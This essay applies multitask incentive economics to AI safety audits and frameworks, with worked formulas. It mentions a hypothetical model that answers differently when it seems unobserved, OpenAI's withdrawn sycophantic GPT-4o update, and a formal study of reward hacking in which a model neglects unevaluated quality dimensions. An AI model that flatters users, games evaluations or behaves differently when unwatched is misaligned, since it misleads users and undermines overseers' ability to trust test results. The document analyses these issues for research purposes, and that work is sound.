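# Multi-task distortion in AI safety assurance: what happens when only checkable safety work is rewarded

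## Which parts of AI safety work outsiders can check

In the economics of incentives, multi-task distortion occurs when a worker has several duties but is rewarded only for those the employer can measure. The worker then tends to shift effort towards the measured duties, and the loss on the others can outweigh the gain. The standard examples are teachers and factory workers. The same reasoning may apply to the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because outsiders can read a company's safety policy or test scores far more easily than they can judge how carefully its staff think about danger.

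In a hypothetical case, a safety team at an AI company has one month before a new model goes on sale. At the end of the month, an outside reviewer will ask for minutes of risk meetings, a record of each test, and the name of the engineer on call for incidents. Half of this paperwork does not exist yet. As the month begins, a tester notices that the model answers one set of questions differently when the wording hints that nobody will read the answers. No rule covers this pattern, and the reviewer will not ask about it. It may be a quirk of phrasing, or a reason to put less trust in the model's good results on other tests. Finding out which would take the whole month.

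The team cannot both finish the documents and investigate the odd result. If it finishes the documents, the reviewer will confirm that they exist and the company will get the credit. If it investigates the result, the reviewer will find gaps in the documents, and the team may end the month with only a belief that the pattern was harmless. Neither choice is obviously wrong, but the team can count on a reward only if it finishes the documents.

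Something close to this happened at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that its tests before launch had generally looked good and that the few users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update and withdrew it three days later. FXStreet's *OpenAI ignored experts when it released overly agreeable ChatGPT* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the launch was "the wrong call". OpenAI had favoured measured signals over an unmeasured one, but the pull came from its own tests and users' approval, so the episode illustrates the choice without showing that regulators or reviewers distort it.

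### Principals, agents and rewards

In economics, the principal is the party that wants work done and sets the rewards, and the agent is the party that does the work and knows more about it. In most models before 1991, the agent had one task, and pay served to make the agent work hard and to divide risk between the two parties. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, gave the agent several tasks, so that pay also directs the agent's attention among them. They cite the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity and clear writing to drill the basic skills on the exam. Similarly, a factory worker paid a fixed sum per item may make more items of worse quality, or wear out a shared machine.

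AI safety has principals and agents at two levels. Regulators, customers and the public want a company to keep its models safe, and the company's leadership acts as their agent. The leadership is in turn a principal to its safety staff. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) lists senior management and the board among the people who lack information, along with customers, governments and rival developers. Only the people who carry out the safety policy see it at close range, and they may even tell an outside reviewer about problems they have kept from their managers. The leadership can also pass outside pressure down to its staff. If the company earns credit for documents, the leadership has a reason to reward staff for producing them.

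"Reward" here covers more than money. A company that meets its legal duties avoids fines and lawsuits, and market access is another reward. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose a system of rigorous audits and expect developers that pass to win government contracts more easily, get insurance on better terms and attract investors. Ratings by outside groups and reputation are softer rewards. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, publishes a list of safety goals that it does not treat as hard commitments, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* points out that the company accepts that missing them would "reflect poorly" on it. For safety staff, the rewards are budget, headcount, promotion and sometimes a bonus. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies could pay bonuses for complying with the safety policy, which would tie an employee's income to what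 a reviewer can confirm.

### The documents and the reviews

Most of what a reviewer asks for derives from the developer's safety framework, its published policy for assessing and managing severe risks from its models, such as helping someone make biological weapons. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) counts at least 12 companies that had a framework in November 2025.

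Frameworks state aims, and an aim is hard to tick off. Auditors therefore break it down into controls. A control is a specific procedure or safeguard whose presence a reviewer can confirm. Homewood and colleagues show how this works with a mock example. The aim is that a company's argument for a model's safety should stay accurate after release. It becomes five controls, each with a yes or a no beside it:

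- two staff members monitor the argument;
- the on-call engineer has a protocol for escalating incidents;
- product managers have a system for sorting user feedback;
- the company reviews its list of threats every quarter;
- the team holds a check-in meeting after each release.

A company could have all five of these sensible measures in place and still let its argument go out of date, if the people at the meetings ask the wrong questions. Few companies appear to look for this problem. Bengio and colleagues report an analysis by the OECD, an intergovernmental body, of 20 organisations that had described their AI risk practices. Few of the 20 systematically checked whether documented controls matched what happened in the world.

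The argument in that example is a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Aviation and nuclear engineering used safety cases long before AI developers did. A risk report is a developer's periodic written assessment of the risk its models pose and the measures against it. It doesn't have to conclude that the models are safe. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months and to acknowledging when it thinks a model poses a significant risk.

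A compliance review checks whether a company does what its safety framework says, while an adequacy review checks whether the framework, as carried out, is good enough to manage the risk. A company with a weak framework can easily pass a compliance review. Anthropic's policy contains both elements. An outside party checks "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes" about once a year, and outside reviewers of a risk report comment on the strength of its reasoning and on whether they disagree with its main claims. Judging a risk report's reasoning and claims requires reviewers who can tell good reasoning about AI risk from bad, and Anthropic concedes that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for this work.

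### From a published policy to an unknown danger

Safety work is checkable if an outsider can confirm its completion or quality with reasonable effort, and hard to verify if an outsider cannot reliably confirm its quality. Most tasks have parts of both kinds. The table lists tasks roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| Task | What an outsider can confirm | What stays hard to judge |
|---|---|---|
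| Publishing a safety framework | The document exists and covers certain topics | Whether the policy would keep risk low |
| Meeting a deadline | Two dates | Whether haste harmed the work |
| Installing a control | Yes or no, given access to records | Whether the control reduces the risk |
| Running a named test | The test ran and gave a certain score | Whether the testers drew out all that the model can do |
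| Interpreting an ambiguous result | Somebody wrote an interpretation down | Whether the evidence favours that reading |
| Deciding to escalate a concern | The concerns that staff raised | The concerns that staff should have raised and did not |
| Looking for unknown dangers | Hours and money spent | Whether the search was any good |

Even safety work that is easy to check has aspects that are hard to check. In 2024 Anthropic's policy called for a round of model evaluations every three months. In an October 2024 entry in its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had finished the latest round three days late. It wrote that the delay let its teams get better at drawing out the model's abilities, and it then lengthened the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. Outsiders can easily confirm the three-day delay, but the improvement in quality is much harder to confirm,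 and a company explaining its own lapse has a reason to describe it favorably.

According to the same entry, some of Anthropic's evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step before it answers. Without these techniques, a model may look weaker, and so safer, than it is. Anthropic disclosed the omission and judged that the evaluations were unlikely to have underestimated the model by much. But a reader who saw only the test's name and score could not have spotted the problem.

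Outsiders can check less of the work further down the table. A log of escalated concerns omits the ones that employees kept to themselves, and Homewood and colleagues list several reasons why employees might do so, including fear of retaliation and the belief that speaking up changes nothing. Anthropic's policy gives a named officer the duty of "making judgment calls" on how to interpret and apply it. An outsider can confirm that the officer exists, but it is harder to tell whether the calls are good. Exploratory risk research, which looks for dangers that no existing test or rule covers, is the hardest to check because a careful search that finds nothing can leave much the same record as a careless one.

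Greater access can make a task in the table easier for outsiders to check. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of audit. The lowest typically takes a few weeks and relies heavily on what the company chooses to provide. At the next level, auditors stay for months, rerun a sample of the company's own tests and interview staff about how decisions are made in practice. An auditor with that much time could well have noticed the missing techniques in Anthropic's evaluations. Some work is therefore hard to verify partly because checking it is expensive, and the line between the two types of work shifts with what outsiders are willing to pay and what companies are willing to show. Brundage and colleagues also warn that auditors easily end up examining "what is most legible rather than what is most risk-relevant", often without meaning to. In their survey of practice at the end of 2025, outside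 assessments concentrated on the models and comparatively seldom looked at a company's safety culture.

Checkable work can improve safety. A control that stops a thief from copying a model is useful whether or not a reviewer knows about it. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 three leading developers tested new models before release, could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon, and put stronger protections in place. These tests were planned, had written results, and changed what the companies did. Being watched can also help. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees tended to perform better when they expected an audit. In the invented case, writing down the on-call engineer's name takes a minute, and not having it could matter a great deal during an incident.

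### Distortion, falsification and underinvestment

Suppose the team spends the month finishing its documents instead of investigating the odd test result. This is multi-task distortion if the investigation was a better use of the month and the team would have chosen it had no review been coming. That holds even though every document is true and everyone worked hard.

If the team recorded a test that never ran, that would be falsification, which is a different problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom illustrate the distortions that testing can cause with a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave geography pupils the answers to questions on a statewide test to improve a performance rating. The same reward can tempt one person to teach narrowly and another to cheat, but the two problems need different remedies. An auditor who catches every lie will find nothing wrong with a complete set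 of true documents. Brundage and colleagues make a related point that a favourable audit of a company's best-behaved product can be accurate but still mislead anyone who takes it as a picture of the whole company.

A company can also do too little safety work overall. With twice the staff, the team could have finished the documents and investigated the odd result. Commercial pressure can cause this underinvestment, and Brundage and colleagues describe safety teams under pressure to narrow their scope or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule. Underinvestment differs from distortion, which is a poor division of effort between tasks, and either can occur without the other. For example, a company could spend heavily on safety but put nearly all of the money into paperwork. Stronger rewards for checkable work could even increase the total effort while making its division worse.

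Multi-task distortion is closely related to Goodhart's law, which holds that once a measure becomes a target, people work towards the measure and lose sight of the outcome behind it. For example, a teacher might drill exam tricks until the scores no longer reflect pupils' skill in arithmetic. Multi-task distortion can occur even when the scores still reflect that skill, because the time spent on arithmetic is taken from something else, such as teaching writing or encouraging curiosity.

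An AI company might do little exploratory research because of distortion, but also because it has a small budget or a shortage of good ideas. Evidence of distortion would have to show that hard-to-verify work shrank, or grew less than it otherwise would have, because the rewards for checkable work went up. The question is whether this happens at AI developers, and whether the loss is ever large enough to cancel what the checkable work achieves.

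## How rewarding one task draws effort from another

Whether a reward for measured work does more good than harm depends mainly on how the worker's tasks compete for effort. Managers faced this competition for years before economists modeled it.

In *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, the management scholar Steven Kerr (1995, updating a 1975 essay) describes an insurance company that wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately. It measured accuracy by counting returned checks and letters of complaint. Underpaid customers complained but overpaid ones mostly did not, so new employees soon learned to pay whenever they were in doubt. The company gave most workers a 4% annual raise, the best 5% and the negligent 3%, but anyone absent or late three times in six months lost the whole raise. This encouraged attendance rather than the performance the company wanted. Kerr blamed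 such cases partly on managers' fondness for simple numbers and partly on the fact that some parts of a job are easier to see than others. His list of common follies includes firms that hope to hear bad news early but reward employees for reporting good news, whether or not it is true.

Kerr advised employers to reward the behaviour they want. He accepted that some employees do good work without any reward, but thought that an employer who gets such work is "only a fortunate bystander". His advice is of little use if nobody can measure the behaviour. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, admits with some embarrassment that the classic economic model could not express the problem in Kerr's title, because it treated everything the employer values as a single output that anyone could measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom supplied a model that can express it, in which a badly chosen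 reward destroys the good work that employees would otherwise do without reward.

### Efforts, costs and rewards

The agent chooses how much effort to put into each of several tasks. Economists write these efforts as a list, or vector, t = (t₁, t₂, …). Two tasks are enough for most purposes, with the principal able to measure task 1 but not task 2. For the invented safety team with a month to spare, task 1 is finishing the documents and task 2 is investigating the odd test result.

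Effort has a private cost to the agent, C(t), which covers fatigue, boredom and whatever else the agent could have done with the time, all expressed in money. The cost function is convex, so each extra hour costs the agent more than the one before. Effort also has a benefit to the principal, B(t), which the principal may never observe. For example, a month's investigation might prevent an accident two years later without anyone knowing.

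What the principal does observe is a signal of each measurable effort:

x = t + ε

Here ε is random noise, with an average of zero and a variance of σ². A large σ² means that the signal is a poor guide to how hard the agent worked. The principal pays the agent according to a straight-line rule:

pay = αx + β

The fixed part of the pay is β. Incentive strength, α, is how much pay rises for each additional unit of measured performance. If α is zero, the agent gets a fixed wage.

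Noise makes pay uncertain, and the agent may dislike uncertainty. The strength of this dislike is r, which is zero for someone who cares only about average pay. Under the model's assumptions about preferences and noise, the agent values a contract at its expected pay, minus the cost of effort, minus a risk charge of ½rα²σ². The principal values it at B minus the expected pay. If we add the two together, the pay cancels, and what remains is the joint surplus:

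B(t) − C(t) − ½rα²σ²

The fixed payment β only divides this surplus between the parties. The best contract is therefore the one that produces the largest surplus, given that the agent chooses his efforts in his own interest.

He adds effort to each task until the next unit costs him as much as it earns him. If Cᵢ is the marginal cost of task i, meaning the cost of one more unit of effort on it, then αᵢ = Cᵢ for every task he works on. Task 2 is unmeasured and earns him nothing, so he stops where C₂ = 0. That point can be above zero effort, because many people enjoy their work up to a limit or would feel ashamed to neglect it, and they continue until more of it becomes a burden.

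Real rewards seldom rise in a straight line with measured results. Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown in 1987 that a straight-line rule is best if the agent works continuously and watches the results accumulate, and if some further conditions hold. Gibbons considers those conditions quite strong. He finds the 1987 paper more useful as a warning about gaming, because an agent who earns a bonus by reaching a threshold has no reason to continue after that. Holmstrom and Milgrom regard their model as best suited to piece rates and sales commissions over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year, and they admit to stretching it further. A pass-or-fail audit has a threshold, so a straight line describes its rewards only roughly.

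### The best reward when one task has no measure

If the principal slightly raises α₁, the reward for task 1, the agent adjusts his effort on both tasks. The adjustment depends on three rates. C₁₁ is the rate at which the marginal cost of task 1 rises as he does more of it, and C₂₂ is the same rate for task 2. C₁₂ is the rate at which the marginal cost of one task rises as he does more of the other.

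Since task 2 still earns nothing, C₂ must stay at zero. If the agent does one more unit of task 1, the marginal cost of task 2 goes up by C₁₂. To bring it back to zero he must change task 2 by

−C₁₂/C₂₂

units. This ratio is the exchange rate between the tasks. Putting it into the rule for task 1, C₁ = α₁, shows how far task 1 responds to the reward. For each unit of α₁, effort on task 1 rises by

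1 / (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)

which is always positive because the cost function is convex.

To find how one more unit of task 1 changes the surplus, let B₁ and B₂ be the benefits of an extra unit of task 1 and task 2.

- The principal gains B₁ from task 1.
- The shift in task 2 changes the benefit by −B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂.
- The agent bears an extra cost of α₁, because he works until marginal cost equals the reward. The shift in task 2 costs him nothing at the margin, because C₂ = 0.
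- The stronger reward exposes him to more risk, at a charge of rσ²α₁(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂).

At the best contract these effects add up to zero. Solving for α₁ gives the result of Holmstrom and Milgrom:

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

The sign of C₁₂ determines whether a reward for task 1 raises or lowers effort on task 2. If C₁₂ is positive, the tasks are substitutes. Work on the documents makes the investigation harder, perhaps because the same tired people must do both, so a reward for documents reduces effort on the investigation. This effect, called effort substitution, lowers the best reward for documents. If C₁₂ is negative, the tasks are complements. Writing up the tests might make it easier to spot what is odd about them, for example. A reward for documents then increases effort on the investigation too, and the best reward is higher than the benefit of the documents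 alone would justify. If C₁₂ is zero, the best reward is B₁/(1 + rσ²C₁₁), as in the older one-task theory, and the principal can set the reward for each task separately.

Even when the two tasks are substitutes, rewarding task 1 is harmful only if the task 2 work that the agent gives up is worth more than the task 1 work that replaces it. In the formula, this happens when B₂·C₁₂/C₂₂ exceeds B₁, which makes the numerator negative.

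The denominator is never less than 1, so noise and risk aversion can shrink the best reward towards zero but cannot change its sign. Measuring task 1 more accurately therefore does not fix the distortion. An auditor who checks every document perfectly reduces σ² to zero but leaves the numerator unchanged.

Surprisingly, the formula omits any interaction between the tasks in the principal's benefits, though it includes the corresponding interaction in the agent's costs, C₁₂. If good documents are worth more to a company that also investigates odd results, that would affect the size of B₁ and B₂, but it would not give the staff a reason to investigate, since they respond to their own costs and rewards.

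### A worked example

Let the agent's cost be

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + k·t₁·t₂ − 6t₁ − 6t₂

and the principal's benefit be

B = 4t₁ + 10t₂

A unit of unmeasured work is therefore worth two and a half times as much as a unit of measured work. The two −6 terms represent the agent's own motivation. He likes the first few units of either task and would do them unpaid. In this example C₁₁ and C₂₂ are both 1, and C₁₂ is k, so k alone determines how the tasks interact.

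Start with k = 0.5, which makes them substitutes. With no reward the agent works until both marginal costs are zero:

t₁ + 0.5t₂ − 6 = 0
t₂ + 0.5t₁ − 6 = 0

The solution is t₁ = 4 and t₂ = 4, and the benefit is 16 + 40 = 56.

Now the principal offers α = 4 for task 1, which is exactly what a unit of task 1 is worth and would seem the natural price to a principal who looked at that task alone. The first equation becomes t₁ + 0.5t₂ − 6 = 4, and the second stays the same. The agent moves to t₁ = 9.33 and t₂ = 1.33. The benefit falls from 56 with no reward to about 50.7 (37.3 + 13.3), even though measured work has more than doubled and the reward would look like a success to anyone who saw only the signal. The agent's private cost has also risen, so the joint surplus falls further, from 80 to 64.

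In the formula, each extra unit of task 1 displaces half a unit of task 2, so the principal gains 4 and loses half of 10, for a net loss of 1. With perfect measurement the best reward is therefore α = −1, a small fine for measured work. Such a fine seldom makes sense in practice. If the agent can lower his measured performance without any loss to himself, he will avoid the fine by looking idle, and the principal does best to offer no reward. Holmstrom and Milgrom use this reasoning to show that zero incentive can be right for a useful task even when the principal can measure it without error.

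Other values of k give different results. The table keeps everything else the same and assumes perfect measurement in the last column.

| k | Efforts with no reward | Efforts at α = 4 | Benefit with no reward | Benefit at α = 4 | Best α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (4, 4) | (9.33, 1.33) | 56 | 50.7 | −1 |
| 0.3 | (4.62, 4.62) | (9.01, 3.30) | 64.6 | 69.0 | 1 |
| 0 | (6, 6) | (10, 6) | 84 | 100 | 4 |
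| −0.5 | (12, 12) | (17.33, 14.67) | 168 | 216 | 9 |

At k = 0.3 the reward still draws effort away from the unmeasured task, but the benefit rises. The break-even point is k = 0.4, where 10k equals 4. A decline in investigations after a company begins to earn credit for its documents is therefore not enough to show whether the company has become less safe. At k = 0.3, α = 4 is still too strong because the extra benefit doesn't cover the agent's extra cost, and a reward of 1 does better. At k = −0.5, α = 4 raises both efforts, and the principal should pay more than twice what a unit of measured work is worth by itself.

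The result also depends heavily on the agent's own motivation. If the two −6 terms are removed and k stays at 0.5, the agent does nothing without a reward, and the benefit is zero. With a reward of 4, the agent does four units of task 1 and none of task 2, for a benefit of 16. The reward does no harm because there was no voluntary effort to displace. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that models with one task usually assume that nobody works without incentive pay. The assumption makes no difference in those models, because a little voluntary effort does not affect the best contract. With several tasks, the assumption can change the answer entirely.

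Some economists therefore study whom a firm hires as well as what it pays for. *Misaligned Agents* (Chaigneau, 2026) models firms that choose among managers with different personal priorities. The best choice is a manager biased towards whatever the firm measures poorly, because the firm can then tie pay strongly to the well-measured results and rely on the manager's preferences to protect the rest. On this account, a company that cares about its social and environmental record may sensibly tie little of its chief executive's pay to that record, provided it hires one who already cares about it.

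### When a fixed wage is best

If k rises to 1, the cost in the example becomes ½(t₁ + t₂)² − 6(t₁ + t₂). This depends only on total effort, so the tasks are perfect substitutes. Without pay, the agent willingly does six units of work and doesn't care how they are split between the tasks. But if task 1 earns even a small reward, he puts all his effort into it, because moving effort from task 2 to task 1 raises his pay without changing his cost.

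Holmstrom and Milgrom build their best-known result on this case. They imagine a homeowner who hires a contractor. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time (task 1) but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice (task 2). Their Proposition 1 holds that the best straight-line contract pays a fixed wage, with α = 0, even if the contractor does not mind risk at all. It rests on three assumptions:

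- **Perfect substitution.** The contractor's cost depends only on total effort, C(t₁ + t₂).
- **An indispensable unmeasured task.** If t₂ is zero, the job is worth nothing to the homeowner, however punctual it is: B(t₁, 0) = 0.
- **Some unpaid work.** The contractor willingly works up to a total of t̄, which is greater than zero, and his cost is lowest there.

The proof compares the three possible kinds of contract.

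With a fixed wage, the contractor works t̄ in total and doesn't care how he divides it, so he accepts the division the homeowner prefers, which is the one with the highest benefit. That benefit is greater than zero because some effort goes to each task. His pay is certain, so there is no risk charge, and the surplus is the benefit minus C(t̄).

With a positive α, the contractor puts all his effort into task 1 and none into task 2, so the benefit is zero. The surplus is then minus the sum of his cost and any risk charge. Since his cost is at least C(t̄), the surplus is lower than under the fixed wage by at least the whole benefit of the job.

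With a negative α, he avoids task 1 and does t̄ units of task 2. The homeowner could ask for the same division under a fixed wage, without the risk charge, so a negative α is never better than a fixed wage, which completes the proof.

Any positive reward, however small, reduces the benefit to zero in an example where k is still 1 and the benefit is (t₁ + 4)·t₂. Under a fixed wage, the best division of the six units of effort is one for task 1 and five for task 2, for a benefit of 25. A reward of α = 4 raises effort on task 1 to ten units and cuts effort on task 2 to zero, so the benefit is zero. The benefit is also zero with a reward of α = 0.1, which draws 6.1 units to task 1 and leaves none for task 2.

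The result depends on each assumption. If the tasks are imperfect substitutes, the agent gives up task 2 gradually as the reward for task 1 rises, and a modest positive reward can be best, as in the row of the table where k is 0.3. If the unmeasured task is useful but not essential, the principal may do better to give it up. With k = 1 and the values reversed, so that the benefit is 10t₁ + 4t₂, the best policy is to pay well for task 1 and accept that nobody does task 2. If the agent does no unpaid work, a fixed wage still does no worse than a bonus, but only because neither produces anything of value. The proof also needs an agent who, when he is indifferent, divides his time as the principal would like. He must therefore know what the principal would like, which is a demanding requirement when the unmeasured task is a matter of judgment. A correct proof does not establish that AI companies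 resemble the contractor in these respects.

The proposition fits a puzzling pattern in real contracts. Home remodelling contracts rarely include a bonus or penalty for timing, although delays are common and miserable for the people living there. Contracts for commercial buildings often include one. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain this by arguing that commercial construction is more standardised, so buyers can specify and check quality, and can therefore reward speed without quality suffering. They also mention another possible explanation, that homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void the deadline. The contrast between the contracts does not show which explanation is right.

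A second result in their paper, that workers should have strong incentives for output when they own the assets they use, offers somewhat better evidence. Suppose task 1 is producing output and task 2 is looking after something whose value nobody can measure well, such as customers' goodwill. If the employer owns the goodwill, strong pay for output will lead the worker to run it down, so pay should be flat. If the worker owns it, he already has a strong reason to protect it, so he also needs strong rewards for output or he will be too cautious.

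Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics firms, many of which sold through their own employees in some districts and through independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard managers thought it was to measure each person's sales. In fast food, firms such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30% of their outlets at the time and franchised the rest. A franchisee kept at least 90% of each extra dollar of sales, while the manager of a nearly identical company-owned outlet typically had no explicit incentive tied to sales or profit. Both patterns fit the model's predictions, but they are evidence about which contracts firms choose. Neither study, as Holmstrom and Milgrom report it, documents workers neglecting goodwill after a firm strengthened the pay for output.

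Holmstrom and Milgrom generalize from these cases that a principal can encourage a task either by rewarding it or by weakening the rewards and temptations of everything that competes with it. If nobody can measure the task, only the second method is available. In the same paper, they also work out how to divide tasks between two agents according to how easy the tasks are to measure.

### Measures that respond to the wrong work

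So far the damage has come from competition between tasks. A reward can also disappoint when there is no competition at all, if the performance measure responds to things other than those that create value. George Baker, another economist, developed this account of distortion in papers of 1992 and 2002. Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, give a compact version, which they credit to work by Feltham and Xie in 1994. In the notation used above, the value of the agent's work and his measured performance are

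value = f₁t₁ + f₂t₂ + noise
measure = g₁t₁ + g₂t₂ + other noise

The pair f = (f₁, f₂) describes how much value each kind of effort creates. The pair g = (g₁, g₂) describes how far each kind of effort moves the measure. The value is too subtle for an auditor or a court to verify, so pay can depend only on the measure. The cost of effort is ½t₁² + ½t₂², with no interaction between the tasks, and neither side minds risk. The agent sets each effort equal to α times its weight in the measure, and the best incentive strength is

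α = (f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) / (g₁² + g₂²) = (‖f‖ / ‖g‖)·cos θ

If we draw f and g as arrows from the same point, ‖f‖ and ‖g‖ are their lengths and θ is the angle between them. The ratio of the lengths is a matter of units and corrects for a measure that rises sharply with little effort. Baker is concerned with the angle. When the arrows point the same way, cos θ is 1, and whatever raises the measure raises value in the same proportions. Cos θ falls to 0 when they are at right angles, and paying for the measure then adds no value.

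In the worked example f is (4, 10). The measure responds only to task 1, so g is (1, 0). The angle is about 68 degrees, and the formula gives α = 4, as in the table row where k is zero. This reward adds 8 to the joint surplus, while a perfectly aligned measure, with weights in the ratio of 4 to 10, would add 58. In general the best reward captures a share of the possible gain equal to the square of cos θ, about 14% here. A measure with equal weights on both tasks misstates what the tasks are worth, but it shrinks the angle to 23 degrees and raises the gain to 49. Gibbons and Kaplan therefore consider a principal who can pay for a new measure with a smaller angle.

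Alignment can also fail because the measure counts work that has no value. Gibbons gives a simple case where only t₁ creates value but the measure adds t₁ and t₂. Sears once paid its car-repair mechanics based on the profits from repairs that customers authorised. Mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and the company dropped the scheme in 1992. If reviewers took length as a sign of care, a safety team could spend a week making its documents longer without acting dishonestly.

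Baker's angle is different from Holmstrom and Milgrom's C₁₂, and a principal who knows only one of them can set a badly wrong reward. Every row of the table has the same f and g, and therefore the same angle of 68 degrees, yet the best reward ranges from 9 down to −1. The simple version of Baker's model cannot show this because it leaves out competition between tasks for the agent's attention, an omission that Gibbons calls potentially important. Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, found that the agent's costs affect which measure is best as well as how strongly to reward it. The best measure leans towards the tasks that the agent finds easy, so it is not the aligned one.

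Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, study an agent, such as a manager, with several projects that may be complements or substitutes. They find that the agent can concentrate too much effort on some tasks and take too little risk as a result. They also find that the best incentive schemes are generally "fragile", because small changes in the setting can disrupt them. To design such a scheme correctly, a principal would need to know the agent's costs fairly well, and accounts don't record costs like C₁₂.

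Choosing whichever measure has correlated most closely with good results in the past does not solve this problem, as Baker showed and Gibbons explains. Two numbers can move together because the same outside events affect both. A division's earnings and the firm's share price both rise in a boom and fall in a slump, so they may be closely correlated. But earnings reflect only short-run actions, while the share price also reflects long-run ones, so a manager paid on earnings has a reason to neglect the long run. A measure should therefore be judged by the actions it encourages once money depends on it. Suppose someone found that AI companies with thorough safety frameworks had fewer accidents. A careful company with a large budget might well have both a thorough framework and few accidents, so the finding would not show that rewarding other companies for thorough frameworks would make them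 more careful.

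## When the prediction applies to an AI company

Holmstrom and Milgrom's contractor works alone, so the effort he puts into meeting the deadline leaves him more tired for everything else. If a regulator starts to reward risk reports, however, an AI company can hire technical writers, lawyers and compliance managers to produce them while its researchers carry on as before. C₁₂ is then close to zero, and rewarding the reports does not reduce investigation.

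Hiring new staff avoids the distortion only if they can do the job without the existing staff. A compliance manager can lay out a risk report, but has to ask a senior researcher what an ambiguous test result means. An executive has to read the report before signing it. The tests named in a safety framework run on the same computers as unplanned experiments. A company can pay for more senior researchers, executives and computers, but adding them takes time.

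Experienced people are probably the hardest to add. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) divides the competence of engineers who analyse hazards in robots, vehicles and medical devices into five parts: domain knowledge, knowledge of standards, operational experience, a sense of context, and judgment. No professional leads in all five. The few who are strong in most of them became so through long careers, and Siddique warns companies not to design their processes around finding such people. AI safety is a younger field, so the shortage may well be worse there.

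Competition can also limit a company's total safety effort. A working paper by Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn, described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, models firms racing to build very capable AI. Favouring speed is underinvestment rather than distortion, but a company that keeps its safety team small has less spare capacity to meet a new reporting duty. If companies add capacity mainly by hiring, distortion should be worst just after such a duty begins and ease over the following years.

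### What follows if the budget is fixed

In the extreme case, the input cannot grow at all. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a result for this case, but their agent is an AI model, the principal is the model's developer, and the budget is the computation the model can spend on a task. The result applies to companies only by analogy.

The quality of the model's work has N dimensions, such as accuracy and brevity. The developer's evaluation covers K of them, and K is smaller than N. The model divides a budget B among the dimensions, so e₁ + e₂ + … + e_N ≤ B, and effort on each has diminishing returns. The developer values dimension i at wᵢ, and the evaluation rewards it at rᵢ. The model behaves as if it gave each dimension this weight:

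evaluated: λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ
not evaluated: (1 − λ)wᵢ

Here λ, a number between 0 and 1, is the degree to which the evaluation drives the model's behaviour. The rest of the weight comes from goals of the developer's that the model has absorbed in training. Dividing each weight by wᵢ gives Wang and Huang's distortion index:

Dᵢ = λrᵢ/wᵢ + (1 − λ) if the evaluation covers dimension i
Dᵢ = 1 − λ if it does not

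Their main proposition is that every unevaluated dimension gets less effort than the developer would want, provided that each dimension gets some, and that the total value of the work falls short of the best possible. In the proof, unevaluated dimensions have the lowest index. If one of them got its ideal effort or more, the rules for dividing effort would give the evaluated dimensions more than their ideal amounts and every other dimension at least its ideal amount, so the total effort would exceed the budget.

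The proposition makes some loss inevitable, but the loss need not be large. Suppose there are two dimensions, each worth 1 to the developer, effort e on either produces 2√e of quality, and the total effort budget is 100. The ideal division is 50 and 50. If the evaluation covers only the first dimension, rewards it at 1, and λ is 0.5, the model puts 80 into the first and 20 into the second. The value of the work falls from 28.3 to 26.8, or about 5%. If λ is 0.9, the division is about 99 to 1 and the loss is about 23%.

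Whether a dimension gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with those of the other dimensions. Wang and Huang also read an index above 1 as a sign of too much effort and an index below 1 as a sign of too little, which is wrong in general. If the reward in the example drops to 0.8, with λ at 0.5, the first dimension has an index of 0.9 but still receives 76 of the 100 units.

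For a company, the doubtful assumption is that the budget is fixed. Suppose a company spends 80 of its safety budget of 100 on documents and 20 on investigation, down from 50. The prospect of market access might lead it to enlarge that budget, but if the proportions stayed the same, the budget would have to reach 250 before investigation returned to 50. Some companies might expand that much from a small base. Wang and Huang also propose computing the index before a model's release, which is possible because a developer can inspect the system that scores the model and compare the model's behaviour with and without evaluation. This wouldn't work for a company, because nobody can inspect a regulator in the same way or rerun the company's year without its auditors.

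### Whether writing things down improves judgment

Documents and investigation might be complements. A researcher who has to explain in writing why an odd result is harmless may notice that the explanation doesn't work. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic has said that write-ups of this kind helped the company.

Siddique's account of judgment, in which engineers learn to judge risk by making predictions and then finding out what happened, suggests when to expect this. Writing a risk assessment is part of this training if the writer commits to a prediction that somebody later compares with events, but not if the writer just restates the framework's headings with "yes" beside each one. Similarly, in Wang and Huang's setting, effort on an evaluated dimension can improve an unevaluated one. This reduces the loss, though some remains as long as the overlap between the two is incomplete.

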